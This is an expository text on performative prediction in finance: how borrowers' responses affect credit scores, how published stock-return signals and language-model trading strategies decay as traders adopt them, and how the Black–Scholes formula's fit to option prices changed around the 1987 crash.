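Knowing their credit score can also lead people to manage their debts better. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) tested this with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. From June 2015, every customer could see a FICO score on the lender's website, along with two "reason codes" naming the main factors behind it. The lender randomly chose about 90% of the customers to receive quarterly emails telling them the score was available, and sent the other 10% no emails. Most of the emailed customers received the emails for two years, but a group of 37,393 received only the first three.

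Over the first year, 48% of the emailed group opened at least one message and 21.4% viewed their score. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that the emails raised the share who viewed it by 8.1 percentage points. After a year:

- The share with a payment at least 30 days late in the previous six months was 0.7 percentage points lower than in the control group, where it was 17.5%.
- The average FICO score was about 0.7 points higher, against 676 in the control group.
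- The share with scores above 620 was higher by just under half a percentage point.

These averages include everyone who never opened an email. If the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores, the whole effect came from the extra 8% who looked, and dividing by that share gives a fall of about 9 points in late payments and a rise of 8.2 points in the score. That assumption is plausible but unproven, because an email from a lender might also remind people to pay. Two findings support it. Adding messages about the cost of a low score or about what other borrowers were doing made no difference, and a year after the short series of emails ended, the people who had received it were doing about as well as those still getting emails.

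The largest drop in late payments, 3.2 points, was among people who started with scores of 600 to 638. In a survey, emailed customers were 3.4 points less likely to overestimate their own scores, which may be one reason their behavior changed. They knew no more than others about which habits are good for credit. Only 3,511 people completed the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the payment records.

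The improvement in payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the gain in credit scores held fairly steady. A late payment can stay on a credit record for up to seven years, so avoiding one helps a person's score long after any change in habits has faded. Scores could then become slightly too favorable even when the original improvement was genuine. Homonoff and colleagues also caution that they saw only what lenders report to credit bureaus. They could not see, for example, whether some people paid their cards on time by running down their savings.

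The trial did not test calibration directly, but a lender could do so with the same design by comparing the two groups' later default rates at equal scores. If emailed borrowers with scores of 660 defaulted more often than other borrowers with that score, some of their extra points would not reflect lower risk. The average gain was under one point, so even 400,000 customers might be too few to detect a difference.

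### Why the difference between gaming and improvement is causal

Past records show which features go along with repayment, but not what happens when someone changes a feature on purpose. Before 2007, people with an old, well-kept account on their records tended to repay, often because they or someone in their household managed money carefully. That reason doesn't apply when someone adds the account to a stranger's record. Setting up automatic payments, by contrast, may lower the risk of default itself, because fewer bills go unpaid by accident.

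In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that any procedure for designing scoring rules that encourage real improvement must also solve a nontrivial causal inference problem. In effect, a developer who could always find such a rule would know which features cause the outcome. Learning this requires an experiment or well-founded assumptions about how the features work, because more data of the same kind isn't enough.

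Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, distinguish gaming from improvement using α_θ(x), the probability that a person with features x repays when model θ is in use. Under gaming, α changes with the model, because some people now have good-looking features without the habits that used to go with them. Under pure improvement, people move to better features and α stays the same, so only the distribution of features changes, which is a covariate shift.

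### Repayment that lenders never see

All these checks need repayment records, which lenders have only for approved applicants. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Lenders must extrapolate from approved applicants to guess how rejected ones would have done. If gaming raises defaults in the lowest approved band and a lender responds by raising its cutoff from 640 to 660, it stops receiving repayment records from that band and can't learn whether the gaming has ended.

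Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on approved loans can cause large errors even when nobody responds to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, a tenth have the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model gives a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and a maximum, say 5, and the lender approves anyone with at least 50%. Fitted to all applicants, the best value is θ = 0, which gives everyone 50% and approves them all. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only the people with x = 1, sees that they all repay, and retrains to θ = 5. The approved tenth now get a forecast of 99.3%, and the rest get 0.7%. A calibration check on approved loans would look almost perfect, while the model rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The example is extreme, since this model can't give both groups a high probability,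 but the lender couldn't detect the error from its own repayment records.

Their remedy replaces each rejected applicant's missing outcome with a range for their chance of repayment. Suppose the lender knows that this chance can't change by more than L for each unit of difference in features. An applicant who is 0.5 units from approved people with a 70% repayment rate must then have a chance within 0.5L of 70%. The method fits the model to actual outcomes for approved applicants and to roughly the worst case within the range for rejected ones. As successive models approve different people, the ranges can only narrow.

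The goal is a performatively stable model, one that best fits the data its own deployment produces. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, if retraining with complete outcomes would converge to such a model, their method eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of it. κ is the largest error that missing outcomes can add in one round, and η is the fraction of the distance to the stable model that would remain after a round of retraining with complete outcomes. If η is 0.5, the errors from successive rounds add up to at most 2κ.

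In a simulated lending market built from FICO data, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, the method came closer to the stable model than any alternative that also had to work without the missing outcomes. Adding approved loans from earlier rounds without the ranges barely helped. The main simulation assumed that a given score always implies the same chance of repayment, so it covers borrowers who raise their scores by becoming more likely to repay, not those who game the score. The method also needs a value for L, which a lender with a strict cutoff can't work out from approved loans. Errors of 50% in L made little difference to the model's loss in the simulation, but the guarantee no longer holds if the value is too low.

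### What lenders can do

A credit score is harder to game when it puts less weight on features that are easy to fake. If each feature j has its own weight θ_j and cost c_j, gaming it adds θ_j²/(2c_j) to the score. Doubling the cost halves this gain, and halving the weight cuts it to a quarter. In the example above, reducing the weight on unused credit from 8 to 4 would lower that feature's contribution from 12.8 points to 3.2. A scoring company can't easily make an account more expensive to rent, so reducing its weight is the practical option, as in FICO 08.

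Removing a feature that borrowers can manipulate also removes information. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt the Fed's model without authorized-user accounts, its overall ability to separate good borrowers from bad barely changed, falling from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard measure. The loss of accuracy was generally greater for people with little credit history of their own, and authorized users with thin files lost 5.2 points on average. Some features are hard to fake but give borrowers nothing they can improve, such as the age of their first account, which increases only with time. Several years of on-time payments are a better choice, because the easiest way to produce them is to pay on time.

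Keeping the scoring formula secret makes it harder for applicants to calculate the best way to raise their scores, but they seldom need to calculate it. FICO's formula was secret when the trade in authorized-user accounts began, and sellers needed to know only that old, clean accounts help. In the Sallie Mae survey, more than 90% of the control group could correctly classify nearly every credit habit they were asked about as good or bad. Secrecy may still protect a specific fraud check, such as Fair Isaac's test for rented accounts, because sellers could use the details to evade it. On this evidence, hiding the score itself would be a mistake, since borrowers who learned theirs paid more reliably for at least a year.

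A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it rejects 10,000 applicants a year and lends to 200 of them, of whom 50 default. It can then estimate that about 25% of rejected applicants would default, give or take 6 points. If each default costs $3,000 and each repaid loan earns $400, the lender loses $90,000 on these loans. It would need about 800 such loans, with about 200 defaults, to draw a precise calibration curve. It could save money by approving more people just below the cutoff, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

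Valdrighi and colleagues use a small sample of this kind to estimate L, so even their method depends on some random lending. Random lending will also harm some borrowers by giving them loans they can't repay, which is a reason to keep the amounts small. And it doesn't measure gaming, because the randomly approved applicants knew about the score and could have responded to it like everyone else.

US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes continued monitoring after a model's release and "outcomes analysis", which compares the model's output with what later happened. If performance drifts outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to scores bought from an outside company. But the guidance sets no enforceable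 standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a matching notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

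Under the guidance, banks should watch for changes in clients and market conditions, but its description of monitoring doesn't separate changes caused by the model from other changes. A bank can start by splitting its calibration checks according to how borrowers reached their scores. At 660, it could compare people who have had that score for two years with people who were at 640 last year, then divide the second group into those who paid down debt and those who became authorized users on someone else's account. A higher default rate throughout the second group could come from a relief program or from gaming. If the rate were higher only among the new authorized users, gaming would be the more likely explanation, and the bank could give those accounts less weight without penalizing people who had reduced their debts.

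## Stock-return signals after publication and after wide adoption

Forecasts of stock returns lose accuracy when other traders respond to them, much as credit scores do when borrowers respond. This happens because the traders' orders move the price that the next buyer pays. Finance researchers can study this decay unusually well because many signals appear in dated journal articles and anyone can look up what the same kinds of shares earned afterward.

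### Why trading on a signal uses it up

A return predictor is a known characteristic of a company, such as a low share price relative to book value, that is associated with higher or lower returns on its shares later. To test one, researchers rank stocks by it, buy the top group and sell short the bottom group (they borrow those shares and sell them, to profit if the price falls). The forecast is an average return, so calibration here means that portfolios forecast to earn 1% a month do so on average.

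Suppose a share costs $100 and a signal implies that it will be worth $102 in a month, a return of 2%. Funds that trust the signal buy until the price reaches $101.50, which leaves later buyers a return of about 0.5%. The $102 forecast may still be right, but the 2% return forecast is now about four times what a new buyer would earn. Funds stop buying once the remaining gain no longer covers trading costs and the risk of being wrong, so the return can shrink without vanishing. But if the 2% was a fair reward for holding a risky share, publicity should make little difference, because investors who understand the risk will still demand the reward.

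### Returns before and after publication

A signal can also earn less than expected because it never worked as well as it seemed. A researcher who tries hundreds of signals and reports the best will report some that did well by chance. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this overfitting from traders' response. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 academic studies, formed a portfolio for each by buying the top-ranked fifth of stocks and shorting the bottom-ranked fifth, and followed the returns through 2013.

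| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns. Monthly returns are 0.150 percentage points lower after the sample ends and 0.337 points lower after publication, which are declines of 26% and 58% from the in-sample average of 0.582%. The simple averages in the table fall by 31% and 55%.

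Returns between the end of a study's data and its publication make it possible to separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of traders. Luck in the original data should disappear as soon as new data arrive, while most traders learn of the signal only when the study is published. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn 0.74% in new data before publication and 0.42% after it. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 0.26 percentage points of the loss to overfitting, because traders who saw early drafts may have caused part of that decline. Publication therefore accounts for at least the other 0.32 points.

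That lower bound assumes nothing else was reducing returns, but trading costs were also falling. When McLean and Pontiff measure each predictor against the average of all predictors in the same month, the declines become 0.179 and 0.310 points. The difference between them, which is the part due to publication, falls from 0.187 to 0.131 points. By that estimate, traders remove about 0.23 points from the 1% signal's return.

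The slow decline in returns is also easier to explain by traders gradually learning of a signal than by overfitting, which should have caused a drop as soon as the sample ended. In the first year after the sample, returns were about the same as before. They were then more than 0.2 points lower until two years after publication, and about 0.4 points lower in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that these estimates for separate periods are imprecise.

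### Why other studies find that most predictors survive

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, report that 82.4% of published stock-return signals, also called factors, replicate. Hou, Xue and Zhang had earlier put the rate at 35%. Using a longer sample, 15 more factors and different portfolio construction raises it to 55.6%, and leaving out factors that the original studies never found significant raises it to 61.3%. Subtracting the return that each portfolio should earn for its exposure to the overall market raises it to 82.4%. A standard correction for testing many factors at once lowers the rate to 75.6%, but a Bayesian model that pools evidence across related factors brings it back to 82.4%. Two of the three researchers work at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, though they have published their data and code.

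These results are compatible with a large decline. A factor replicates in this sense if its average return over the whole period is clearly different from zero, and one that fell from 1% to 0.42% a month could easily meet that test. McLean and Pontiff also reject the idea that returns vanish. Jensen and colleagues add that some decline is normal, because an investor who initially believes that a new factor earns nothing should move that estimate only part of the way toward a good result in one sample. The decline in their data is somewhat larger than this reasoning predicts, and they do not settle whether traders or overfitting caused the excess.

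Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, took on the easier task of reproducing the original results and succeeded for 98% of the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers. Estimates of how much returns fell after publication vary more. Jensen and colleagues cite Chen and Zimmermann's bias-corrected estimate of only 12%, and a study by Jacobs and Müller that found a reliable decline in the United States but in no other country.

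Signals that nobody published have decayed about as much as published ones. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, calculated 29,000 ratios from company accounts. For each of 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that had predicted returns in the same sample years. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%. If publication caused most of the decay, the selected ratios should have kept more of their return. Part of the explanation is that many of them measure the same things as published predictors, such as investment or share issuance, so traders who acted on the published version would have eroded the returns of both.

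However, overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues looked at the 20 types of ratio that predicted returns best from 1963 to 1980. Their average return did not fall from 1981 to 2004, and luck would not have lasted 24 years. After 2004, it was only 40% as large as in the original period. Other researchers have suggested that returns fell because the internet made information easier to get, which would be outside drift, or because investors learned from academic papers, which would be model-caused.

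### Crowding and the signals that fade fastest

Trading records give more direct evidence that investors acted on published predictors. McLean and Pontiff found that after publication, trading volume in the stocks in a predictor's portfolio rose by 18.7% beyond the general trend. Short sellers had already favored the stocks with low predicted returns, by a margin of 0.143% of shares outstanding, and that margin widened by 0.315 percentage points after publication.

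After publication, a predictor's portfolio also began to move with the portfolios of other published predictors. Before publication, a 1% return on other unpublished portfolios was associated with a 0.75% return on the predictor's portfolio, and returns on published ones were unrelated to it. Afterward, the link with unpublished portfolios nearly disappeared, and a 1% return on published ones was associated with a return of about 0.64%. A likely reason is that the same funds trade many published signals and buy or sell them all when money flows in or out. Crowding therefore adds risk as well as reducing returns. In August 2007, quantitative stock funds with similar positions cut them at the same time (Kohli, 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*).

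Signals with the highest original returns lose the most after publication. In McLean and Pontiff's data, a predictor that had earned 0.4 percentage points a month more than average saw its monthly return fall by about 0.22 points more than average. Traders have more reason to pursue such a signal, but its original returns are also more likely to reflect luck. Returns after publication were lower in liquid stocks with little stock-specific risk, where trading is cheap and safe. Returns on predictors built only from prices and trading data fell the most, though the difference was not statistically significant.

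Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, studied the Sharpe ratios (average return divided by volatility) of 72 published strategies. The ratios fell by 43% on average after publication, and the fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Publication year alone explained 30% of the differences in decline between strategies, which could mean that traders now react faster or that researchers now search harder for lucky results. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depends on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a signal explained almost none of the remaining differences. There is therefore reason to doubt a new, complicated signal even if no other trader knows about it.

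### Trading signals from language models

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. For overnight news, they bought the shares with good news and shorted those with bad news when the market opened, then closed the positions at the end of the day. Before trading costs, the strategy earned 0.34% a day, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97.

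That ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of language models but call the evidence "suggestive". In their theory, the first price after news is an average of traders' opinions. As more traders adopt the model's reading, that price moves closer to it, so traders can profit less from later drift.

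Adoption can't explain the steepest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, because almost all of 2022 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and the version of GPT-4 in the study dates from March 2023. The figures are also noisy, since an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, which is 2 for a single quarter and about 1.5 for five months. The fall from 2.33 to 1.22 is smaller than its standard error, and the fall from the first figure to the last is only about twice its standard error. Still, Lopez-Lira thinks the basic strategy has probably stopped working, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*.

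Newer models may find signals that older ones missed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy by Didisheim and colleagues that trades on information in news articles beyond the standard facts about a company. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 1.5 with a 110-million-parameter language model to 4.1 with a 405-billion-parameter one. A firm that tests such a strategy on its own cannot see how many others are running a similar one on the same news.

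Meng and Chen (2026) put adoption into a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its excess return:

h(φ) = ln 2 / (θ + δ(φ)).

φ measures how widely investors have adopted AI, θ is the part of the decay rate that doesn't depend on adoption, and δ(φ) is the part that does. If θ is 0.1 a year and δ(φ) is zero, the half-life is 6.9 years. If δ(φ) is 0.3 a year instead, the half-life falls to 1.7 years. The formula comes from a theoretical model.

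### Many investors using the same model

Investors who use the same model may make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how similarly language models respond to the same information, but the evidence below on how that similarity affects markets comes from simulations.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly seven language models trade. The researchers gave each model 64 trading scenarios and recorded what it chose to buy or sell. They subtracted the part of each answer explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then correlated the remainders between pairs of models. The correlations were higher among more capable models, while having the same developer made no clear difference. All 21 pairs come from the same seven models, so the comparisons overlap heavily.

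If the leftover parts have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as traders join. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. With 100 traders, the variance is almost 50 times what it would be if they acted independently.

They then simulated a market in a single share, with some traders run by one language model and the rest trading at random. As the proportion of model-run traders rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. But when those traders all read the same eight comments wrongly claiming that the share's stated value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error in a market of only model-run traders reached five to seven times the baseline. These figures can't be applied to real markets, because it is easy to price a share more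 accurately than random traders do, and real investors don't all read the same comments.

Other studies differ on how similar language models are to one another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. In research published by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, investors controlled by language models were less prone to runs than those controlled by a simpler learning algorithm. The language-model investors also behaved in varied ways that were hard to predict.

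Kohli's results are all simulations too, and the agents in them follow programmed rules instead of consulting a language model. They represent automated advisers that manage clients' savings. Kohli takes the correlation of 0.48 between models from Ross and colleagues, and the chance that two clients use the same provider, 0.66, from market shares of chatbots. He assumes that 40% of the variation in advice is personal to the client. The correlation between two clients' views is then

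0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49,

and any large number of clients behaves like 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the number would be only 3.5.

In the simulation, these shared views crowded individual stocks but did not cause market-wide selling, because an adviser that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it. That selling came from automatic rules that cut holdings when volatility or losses rise. Spreading clients equally over ten providers barely changed the worst five-day falls. Varying the rules between clients, spreading orders over five days and capping trades under stress together reduced those falls by 63%. Having several providers did help when one of them failed. False information fed to a provider with 80% of clients pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10% of clients.

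### What trading firms can do

A firm can divide a signal's live Sharpe ratio by the ratio in its backtest, the simulated trading record on past data. The median result was 0.55 for the published strategies that Falck and colleagues studied, so a new signal whose live ratio is half its backtest ratio is close to typical. A secret signal should lose less to rivals, but it can still be overfitted. The firm also has to adjust for the number of stocks traded, because under a simple assumption the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of that number. Under that assumption, a signal backtested on 3,000 stocks and traded on 1,000 would show a ratio 42% lower even if it had not decayed.

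A signal's decay can take years to show in live returns. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years of returns. By this rule, a fall from 1 to 0.5 takes 16 years to reach twice its standard error, while a fall from 3 to 1.5 takes less than two years. For signals with low Sharpe ratios, a firm needs earlier warnings, such as growing short interest in the stocks it shorts or a rising correlation between its signal and published ones.

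A firm can estimate its own price impact by comparing the price when it decided to trade with the price it got. Kohli's simulations use a common rule, in which impact is proportional to daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. The table sets impact equal to this product for a stock with 2% daily volatility and $100 million of daily trading, and treats impact as the only cost.

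| Order | Impact cost | Profit if the signal gains 0.60% | Profit if it gains 0.30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | $8,000 | −$4,000 |
| $9 million | 0.60% | $0 | −$27,000 |

When the signal's gain halves, the most profitable order shrinks to a quarter of its size, here from $4 million to $1 million, and the profit falls to an eighth. A firm that sets its capacity from the backtest and never revises it can therefore lose money on a signal that still predicts returns.

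Rivals' orders push prices in the same direction as a firm's own, so the firm can mistake their impact for its own. To check, the firm could skip a random tenth of the trades the signal recommends. If the skipped stocks rise just as early as the ones it buys, its own orders aren't using up the gain. The test costs about a tenth of the signal's profit, and it can't show whether rivals copied the signal or the market became more efficient for other reasons.

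A firm should decide in advance when to retire a signal, for example when the expected gain no longer covers the cost of the smallest order worth placing. Retirement is easier to reverse in stock trading than in lending. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a firm can use public share prices to keep calculating what a retired signal would have earned. These hypothetical returns leave out price impact, which the firm must subtract before deciding whether to trade the signal again.

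## Option prices and the Black–Scholes model before and after 1987

The Black–Scholes formula, which gives a price for a stock option, at first became more accurate as traders acted on it, because their trades pushed option prices toward the formula's values. Acting on a published return signal has the opposite effect, because it uses up the profit the signal predicted. By 1986 the formula fit option prices very closely. The fit broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987 and never recovered. Trading based on the same mathematics may have made that crash worse.

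### What the formula predicts

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike, on or before a given date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula for the value of an option in 1973. Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, derived the same result in a different way. For a call that the holder can use only on its last day, on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

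C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on safe loans. Traders can look up these four inputs, but they have to estimate the fifth, the volatility σ, which is the standard deviation of the share's returns over a year. N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d.

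Suppose the share price and the strike are both $100, the option has six months left, the interest rate is 5% and volatility is 20%. Then d₁ is 0.247, d₂ is 0.106, and the call is worth $59.77 − $52.88 = $6.89. The two terms also describe a way to copy the option. A trader buys about 0.6 of a share for $59.77, borrows $52.88 of the cost, and keeps adjusting the holding as the share price moves. At expiry, the trader has the same payoff as the owner of the call. If the call sold for more than $6.89, traders could sell it, copy it and keep the difference. This works only if traders can trade constantly, at no cost and without affecting the share price, and if the price never jumps.

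Traders also use the formula in reverse. If the call in the example sells for $8.26, the volatility that produces this price, called the option's implied volatility, is 25%. A share has only one volatility, so all options on it with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, calls this a minimal prediction of the formula. Testing it resembles checking calibration at each level of risk, because the formula has to fit at every strike and not just on average. But the test compares the formula with market prices, not with what the share does later, so the formula can pass even if traders misjudge the risk.

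### How the fit improved

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened in 1973, the year Black and Scholes published their formula. According to MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the formula fit option prices only approximately at first, but the fit improved rapidly during the 1970s.

Rubinstein tested the Black–Scholes formula on options on 30 companies from 1976 to 1978, taking two options at a time with different strikes. For each pair, he found the single volatility that made the larger of the two pricing errors as small as possible. Whatever the true volatility, the formula misprices at least one of the two options by that much or more. The errors were around 2%, which is small compared with the noise in the prices. In one of Rubinstein's examples, a Polaroid option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share stayed at $37.50. In 1986,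 the same test on S&P 500 index options gave errors below 1%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because an index is less likely to jump than a single share.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, give two reasons for the improvement. Markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and traders used the formula to find mispriced options. In a trade known as spreading, a trader who saw one call with an implied volatility of 20% and another on the same share with 25% might buy the first and sell the second. Such trades raise the cheaper option's price and lower the more expensive one's, which narrows the gap between their implied volatilities. Rubinstein's test measured these gaps, so spreading would have directly improved the formula's results. MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry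 Barnes, meaning that using a model makes the world more like the model.

A simpler explanation is that the formula was right and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie accepts that traders' use could not have made just any formula accurate. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published double the correct value, traders who relied on it would have lost money and dropped it. US regulators also abolished fixed brokerage commissions in 1975, for reasons that had little to do with option theory, and cheaper trading would have helped traders whatever method they used to spot mispricing. That part of the improvement would be outside drift. The timing alone can't show how much each cause contributed, but only the formula's spread among traders explains why prices would converge on its values in particular.

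### The skew after the crash

On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and futures on the index, which should have moved with it, fell by 29%. The table shows Rubinstein's minimum errors for pairs of index calls, one with a strike about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above. Each figure is the median of daily samples.

| Year | Minimum error | Minimum error per $100 of the index |
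|---|---|---|
| 1986 (from April) | 0.7% | $0.04 |
| 1987 | 1.6% | $0.12 |
| 1988 | 7.0% | $0.55 |
| 1989 | 7.7% | $0.60 |
| 1990 | 11.2% | $0.91 |
| 1991 | 13.1% | $0.89 |
| 1992 (to August) | 15.3% | $0.86 |

The dollar error stopped growing after 1990, so the later rises in the percentage error probably reflect lower option prices more than a worsening fit. Only about a fifth of the trading days in 1987 came after the crash, too few to double the year's median error by themselves, which suggests that the fit had begun to worsen earlier.

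The errors were all in the same direction. Implied volatility was about 18.5% at the low strike and 17% at the high one in 1986, compared with about 19% and 12.5% in 1992. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew, or smile, and it makes protection against a large fall expensive. With the index at 100, six months left and an interest rate of 5%, a put with a strike of 91 costs $0.34 at a volatility of 12.5% and $1.30 at 19%.

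### How portfolio insurance may have deepened the crash

Portfolio insurance was a trading strategy that used the recipe for copying an option to try to keep a fund's value from falling below a set floor. In the earlier example, an investor with $104.42 who wants at least $100 in six months puts $59.77 into shares, which buys 0.6 of a share, and $44.65 into safe bonds. The investor must then sell shares as the price falls and buy them as it rises. If the price drops immediately from $100 to $90, the investor must cut the holding from 0.6 to 0.31 of a share, and if it drops to $80, to 0.09.

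One small fund can do this without affecting the market, as the theory requires. When many large funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down, which triggers more sales under the rule. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further 0.5% fall, bad news that would have lowered the market by 5% lowers it by 5% / (1 − 0.5) = 10%.

The strategy also fails if prices fall too fast for investors to trade. An investor who still holds 0.6 of a share when the price reaches $80 has $92.47 in total, about $5.50 less than is needed at that point to protect the floor. Funds in this position have to sell after the market has dropped.

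MacKenzie calls it "counterperformativity" when using a model makes the world less like the model. Portfolio insurance may be an example, because it came from option theory and may have helped to cause the kind of sudden fall that the theory ruled out. Markets seldom behave exactly as a model describes, but MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, distinguish this ordinary failure from cases where using the model "actively undermines the postulates of the model". They treat October 1987 as the leading example of a market that changed because traders used a model to hedge (offset their risks).

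### How much of the change the model caused

Portfolio insurance plausibly deepened the crash, but the evidence is incomplete. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with the predictions of a general model of price impact, and the 1987 fall was close to the prediction. Heavy selling could therefore account for a fall of that size. But the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the insurers, since some of their clients might have sold in a panic anyway. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, counts the strategy among several investor fashions that contributed to the crash. MacKenzie concludes that portfolio insurance's share of the blame seems impossible to determine.

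The skew has a good explanation that doesn't depend on what caused the crash. At the volatility implied by 1986 option prices, a typical daily move in the index is about 1.1%, so a one-day fall of 20% is about 20 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the formula. After the crash, traders knew that such a fall could happen. Anyone who had held puts with low strikes through that week made a huge profit, both because the index fell and because implied volatilities tripled or quadrupled. People who sold such puts afterward had reason to charge more. Rubinstein calls the new attitude "crash-o-phobia". He co-founded the firm that pioneered portfolio insurance, so he was not a neutral observer, but his explanation fits the direction of the skew.

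The skew also has an explanation unrelated to fear. Rubinstein cites David Shimko's study of options on another index, the S&P 100, from 1987 to 1989, which found that implied volatility tended to rise when the index fell. Under the Black–Scholes assumptions, the two should be unrelated. If volatility rises in falling markets, large declines are more likely than the formula implies, and options that pay out after them should cost more.

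Rubinstein considered whether the formula was still right and market prices were wrong. If so, investors who sold low-strike options and bought high-strike ones from 1988 to 1992 should have made considerable profits. He did not test this because he was confident that such profits had not been available. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because someone who sells crash insurance, even at a fair price, makes money in most years without a crash.

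Brisset (2017) argues in *On Performativity* that the Black–Scholes formula never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fit the theory behind the formula. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already given grounds for doubting that theory in the 1960s, when he proposed a model of prices in which calm periods could end in sudden, huge changes. Many economists resisted his model because it undermined their standard statistical methods.

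Brisset's objection is persuasive about share prices but less so about option prices. Traders who spread options could bring option prices into line with one another, and Rubinstein's early tests suggest that they did. But these traders could not make the stock market move in small, smooth steps. The model's close fit in 1986 was therefore evidence of how traders priced options, and only weak evidence about the risk of a crash.

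The episode also shows a limit of the basic distribution map, in which a given model always produces the same data. Traders had the same formula in 1986 and 1992 but faced very different prices because of what had happened in between.

### Refitting volatility every day

Traders kept the formula but stopped using a single volatility. Each day they recalculate the implied volatility at every strike and expiry date for which they have a price, and interpolate to fill the gaps. In the 1992 figures, implied volatility was 19% at a strike of 91 and 12.5% at 109, so linear interpolation gives 15.75% at 100. Traders would then put 15.75% into the formula to price an option with a strike of 100.

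The table reproduces today's prices but can't describe the index correctly, because the index can't have a volatility of both 19% and 12.5% over the same six months. The contradiction matters when a dealer hedges, because the dealer can have the right price for an option and still hedge it wrongly. Suppose a dealer owns the $6.89 call and has sold short 0.6 of a share against it. If the share falls by $1 and volatility stays at 20%, the call loses about 58 cents and the short position gains 60. If implied volatility rises by half a point as the share falls, the call loses only about 45 cents, and the dealer gains 15 cents that the hedge should have prevented. A $1 rise with the opposite change in volatility would produce a loss.

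Rubinstein proposed a different fix, the implied binomial tree, which represents the future of the index as a branching series of up and down moves and allows volatility to depend on the index level and the date. He solves for moves and probabilities that reproduce the day's option prices. A tree with 200 steps has 60,301 unknowns and the same number of equations. Unlike the table, the tree gives a consistent description of how the index might move, but many other descriptions could match the same day's prices. It also leaves out sudden jumps as a cause of the skew, though it can still fit prices that reflect fear of them.

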